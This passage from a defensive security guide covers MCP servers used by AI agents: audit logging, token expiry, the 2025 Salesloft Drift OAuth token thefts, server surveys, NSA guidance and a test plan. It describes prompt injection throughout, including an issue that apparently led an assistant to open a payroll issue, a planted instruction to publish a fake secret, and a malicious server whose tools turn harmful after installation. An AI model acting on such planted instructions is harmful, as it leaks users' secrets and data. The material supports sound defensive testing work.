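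### What logs can't show, and what they expose

The assistant read issue 57 six seconds before it opened the payroll issue, which suggests that the stranger's text caused the later calls but doesn't prove it. The model will probably give a plausible explanation if asked, but that isn't a record of what happened inside it. A better test is to rerun the saved conversation many times with and without issue 57. If the model requests the payroll issue only when issue 57 is present, the injection is very likely the cause.

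That test requires the host to keep the conversation, which creates a privacy risk. Keeping the arguments of calls does too, because they include comments, search terms and sometimes salaries or passwords. In August 2025, thieves copied the text of support cases belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It doesn't ask customers for such secrets, but they sometimes paste them into requests for help. Secrets could end up in an agent's log in the same way.

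NSA asks operators to log the exact parameters of every call and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Full parameters make an investigation much easier, but for free text a digest is often the better choice, because an investigator can check whether a call contained a particular text without the log storing it. An ordinary hash is too weak for short values such as salaries, because an attacker can hash every plausible salary and look for a match. The server should therefore compute the digest with a secret key, as in the sample record.

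A reasonable compromise for the code server is to log the tool, repository and issue number in full, but only digests of the comments. If investigators need the comments themselves, the server can keep encrypted copies for 30 days under a key that only the investigators can use. After that, they could still confirm a suspected leak from the digests, but not discover an unknown one.

### How long a stolen credential works

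Let *D* be the time between a theft and someone revoking the credential, and *L* the time left before the stolen access token expires. The table assumes that the thief takes a 15-minute token just after the client receives it, so *L* is 15 minutes.

| What the thief has | Exposure | Revoked after 5 minutes | Revoked after 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A static key with no expiry date | *D* | 5 minutes | 12 days |
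| An access token that the server checks offline | *L* | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The same token and its refresh token | up to *D* + 15 minutes | up to 20 minutes | up to 12 days and 15 minutes |
| An access token that the server checks with its issuer on every call | the smaller of *D* and *L* | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

A server that checks a token offline verifies its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, so it accepts a revoked token until it expires. The token's short lifetime limits the damage, but only if a thief can't renew it. A thief who can also use the refresh token can get a new access token just before the revocation and use it for another 15 minutes.

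Many authorisation servers replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the assistant will later present the same token, which is no longer valid. The authorisation server can't determine which of them is the thief, but it can revoke the whole grant. This happens quickly if the assistant renews its token every 15 minutes, but can take much longer if the assistant is idle while the developer is away.

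Checking every token with its issuer adds a request to each call, makes the MCP server depend on the authorisation server's availability, and reveals to the authorisation server when the developer is working. The code server could limit these checks to tools that publish, merge, delete or change settings, and validate tokens offline for tools that only read. If it reused each result for one minute, a revoked token might still work on the first group of tools for up to a minute.

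Revoking the assistant's token also leaves other access in place. The MCP server may hold a separate token for the developer's account at the code host, and the agent may have created keys or added members to a repository. The employer should revoke the assistant's grant and the server's token, remove any access the agent created, then search the leaked text for passwords and keys and replace any it finds.

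### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. They let Drift act on its customers' accounts with other services, as an MCP server's downstream tokens do, although Drift didn't use them for MCP. Many gave access to Salesforce, which companies use to manage customer records.

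| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An attacker gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
| Later, date not published | The attacker enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
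| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The account of the break-in comes from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security company Mandiant. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Salesforce itself had no flaw for the attacker to exploit. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

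The thieves took OAuth refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so their access was not short-lived. At least 12 days passed between the first known use of the tokens and their revocation. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft, in its first public notice, asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft.

The tokens also gave broad access. Cloudflare used Drift's chatbot to let visitors to its website contact the company, which hardly requires the ability to export every support case. With Drift's credential, the attacker could list every type of object in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count its users and customer accounts, and export the text of its support cases.

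Cloudflare's logs also show how quickly an attacker can export data. The attacker first logged in on 12 August and explored for several days. The export ran on 17 August from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, less than three and a half minutes. A single 15-minute token would have been enough for the export, but the attacker would have had to explore within the same 15 minutes or steal another token.

The attacker deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. An agent's credential should therefore never let the agent delete its own audit records.

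The source address mattered most in detecting the theft. In a log that showed only the user, client and scope, the thief's calls would have looked like Drift using its own access. Salesloft published Drift's own addresses and told its partners to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect.

A service can enforce the same rule before any data leaves. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Few companies had set up such limits, which CyberScoop says takes manual, often laborious work and help from every supplier involved.

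In an MCP deployment, address limits suit a gateway better than a developer's laptop, because a laptop's address changes often and a gateway's is usually fixed. The code host could accept the gateway's credential only from the gateway's address, so a copy would not work from anywhere else. An attacker who had taken control of the gateway could still use the credential.

Okta also recommends DPoP, but it would have stopped the Drift thieves only if they couldn't also get the client's private key. They had entered the cloud environment where Drift kept its tokens, so a key stored beside the tokens would have given little protection. The key would have been harder to copy if it had been kept in separate hardware that signs requests without releasing it.

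OAuth made it easier to end the access because Salesloft could revoke the tokens centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves in each product.

The same kind of theft happened again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes how attackers began stealing and reusing tokens from Gainsight, another Salesforce add-on, in late October. Okta says its address limits protected it again.

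### What surveys show about MCP servers

The often-quoted figure that only 8.5 per cent of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix, which sells credential security products. Astrix collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories, then used a language model to judge whether each repository contained a real server and what credentials it used.

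| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need a credential | 88% |
| Servers that use static keys or access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers with an unknown type of credential | 26.4% |
| Servers using API keys that simply read them from environment variables | 79% |

About 30 per cent of the repositories were not real servers, so the sample is closer to 3,600 servers than to the 5,200 in the headline. The share using OAuth would be 8.5 per cent if none of the servers with an unknown credential type used it, and about 35 per cent if all of them did. Among servers whose credential type the model identified, the share is 8.5 ÷ (53 + 8.5), or about 14 per cent.

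Skverer examined open-source code, not running servers, and favoured popular repositories. Many such servers run on the user's own machine, where the MCP specification advises against using its OAuth scheme. The study focused mainly on how servers get access to the services behind them, not how clients prove their authority to the server. It is reasonable evidence that published MCP code relied heavily on static keys in 2025, but it provides little evidence about remote servers in 2026.

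Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, gives the same percentages without these qualifications. Dumbris also says that the sample included enterprise deployments and that the data came partly from the behaviour of running servers, but Skverer's description of the method mentions neither.

A more recent scan, The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, reports that 41 per cent of the servers had no authentication, and that many others checked credentials for tool calls but let anyone list the tools. This is weak evidence, because the page doesn't make clear who did the work and refers to a revision of MCP, 2025-11-05, that doesn't exist. Some servers may also be open on purpose, such as a public weather service.

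Static keys are common in other agent products too. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that administrators can use a long-lived API key to authorise three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot. The figure doesn't show how many customers chose that option.

These percentages don't show how many servers check a token's audience or a user's right to a particular object, which are the checks that matter most once a server accepts tokens. An operator can find out whether its own servers make these checks only by testing them.

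### What the NSA asks of operators

NSA's guidance of May 2026 makes nine recommendations. Applied to the developer's employer, they would mean roughly this:

| Recommendation | What the employer would do |
|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | Avoid abandoned servers, and review the code of new ones |
| Design for boundaries | Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections |
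| Validate parameters | Check each argument's type, range, size and context |
| Constrain and sandbox tools | Use the operating system to block files and networks a tool doesn't need |
| Sign and verify messages | Add signatures, expiry times and protection against repeated messages |
| Filter and monitor outputs | Treat each tool's result as untrusted before passing it on |
| Log calls and detect problems | Record parameters and identities, and send the logs to the security team's monitoring system |
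| Track and patch vulnerabilities | Keep a list of every agent and tool, with its version |
| Scan the network | Look for MCP servers that are open, outdated or unapproved |

The network scan is a good place to start, because the employer can't log or revoke access through a server it doesn't know about. The NSA adds that servers may change ports, so a single scan isn't enough.

Signing messages is harder than the guidance suggests. MCP has no standard way to do it, so an employer could sign messages only where it controls both the client and the server. Signing would have an advantage over DPoP, because a signature inside the JSON message can cover the tool's name and arguments.

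NSA also advises operators to prefer a local server for private data. This keeps the data away from another company, but local servers usually have many privileges, so the advice makes sense only if operators also follow the advice on sandboxing.

The guidance refers to revision 2025-11-25, so some of its criticism is out of date. The criticism of session identifiers doesn't apply to servers that support only revision 2026-07-28, which has no sessions. The criticism that authorisation is optional is still valid.

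### A test list with expected results

The tests below use two accounts, a test copy of each repository and a fake secret in the test copy of `payroll`. Most of the expected results follow from MCP's authorisation rules and security guidance.

| Test | What to send | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong audience | A valid token for the calendar server | 401, and no call to the code host |
| Expired token | A token that expired ten minutes ago | 401 |
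| Missing scope | `add_comment` with only `issues:read` | 403 naming `issues:write`, and no comment |
| Another user's handle | The developer's review handle with the second account's token | The same answer as for a handle that doesn't exist |
| Another user's data | A request for a repository the account may not read | A refusal that doesn't invite the client to ask for more scopes |
| Altered redirect | A sign-in request with one character changed in the redirect path | An error page, and no code sent to either address |
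| Revoked token | A call after revocation | Refusal within the planned exposure time |
| Injected instruction | An issue telling the agent to publish the fake secret | The secret appears nowhere outside `payroll` |

For the altered redirect, the tester should change the path and not the port, which may legitimately vary.

Each test needs a matching request that should succeed. Otherwise a broken server that refuses everything would pass. The tester should also confirm that every attempt, allowed or refused, appears in the log with the right user and reason.

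The injection test needs two parts, because a model may happen to ignore the planted instruction during the test. To test the limits, the tester can write a harmful call by hand, or save one from an earlier model run, and submit it directly to the server, as in the paired replay experiments. If the server refuses the call, the refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgement. To test the model, the tester has to run the whole task many times, varying the wording of the planted instruction. If none of *n* independent runs leads to a harmful call, the true rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, or about 3 per cent after 100 runs.

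A deployment that passes its tests may fail them later even if the operator changes nothing. NSA warns that servers can often gain new capabilities after approval without the user being asked again. In a demonstration it cites, a malicious MCP server offered a harmless tool at installation and switched to harmful instructions after the second use. The host or gateway can store a digest of each server's tool list and, if the list changes, block the new version until someone has reviewed it and repeated the tests. A tool's behaviour can also change while its entry in the list stays the same, so the tests should also run on a schedule.

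### Measuring the cost of the limits

The operator should run ordinary tasks alongside the attacks and measure how much the limits interfere with those tasks, because a server could stop every attack by refusing every call.

The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate calls that the limits block. Even a low rate can disrupt long tasks. If the limits wrongly refuse 1 per cent of calls, independently of one another, and a task needs 20 calls, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is:

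```text
1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%
```

Wrongly refusing 1 per cent of legitimate calls can also overwhelm the people who read alerts. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is harmful and the limits always catch it. In every 10,000 calls, they would also refuse about 100 legitimate ones, so only about 1 per cent of refusals would involve a harmful call. Reviewing a sample of refusals shows which rules cause most of the mistakes.

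The host should count the approval prompts shown per task, because people who see many of them approve more harmful calls. It should also record how often users refuse. If nobody has refused a prompt in months, it may be unnecessary, or people may have stopped reading it, so the operator should test it with a harmless request before removing it.

The operator should measure delay across the whole task. If checking a token with its issuer takes 30 milliseconds, 20 calls add 0.6 seconds. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds for prompts with a short description, so two approval prompts would add about 33 seconds. Removing one unnecessary prompt would save far more time than checking tokens offline. Averages can hide a few very slow tasks, so the operator should also look at the slowest 5 per cent.

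The operator can also use the audit log to find permissions that nobody needs. If the developer's assistant holds `code:read` but hasn't used it for 30 days, the authorisation server can remove it from her grant, and the assistant can make a step-up request when a task requires it. If that request comes within a day or two, the server probably shouldn't have removed the permission.
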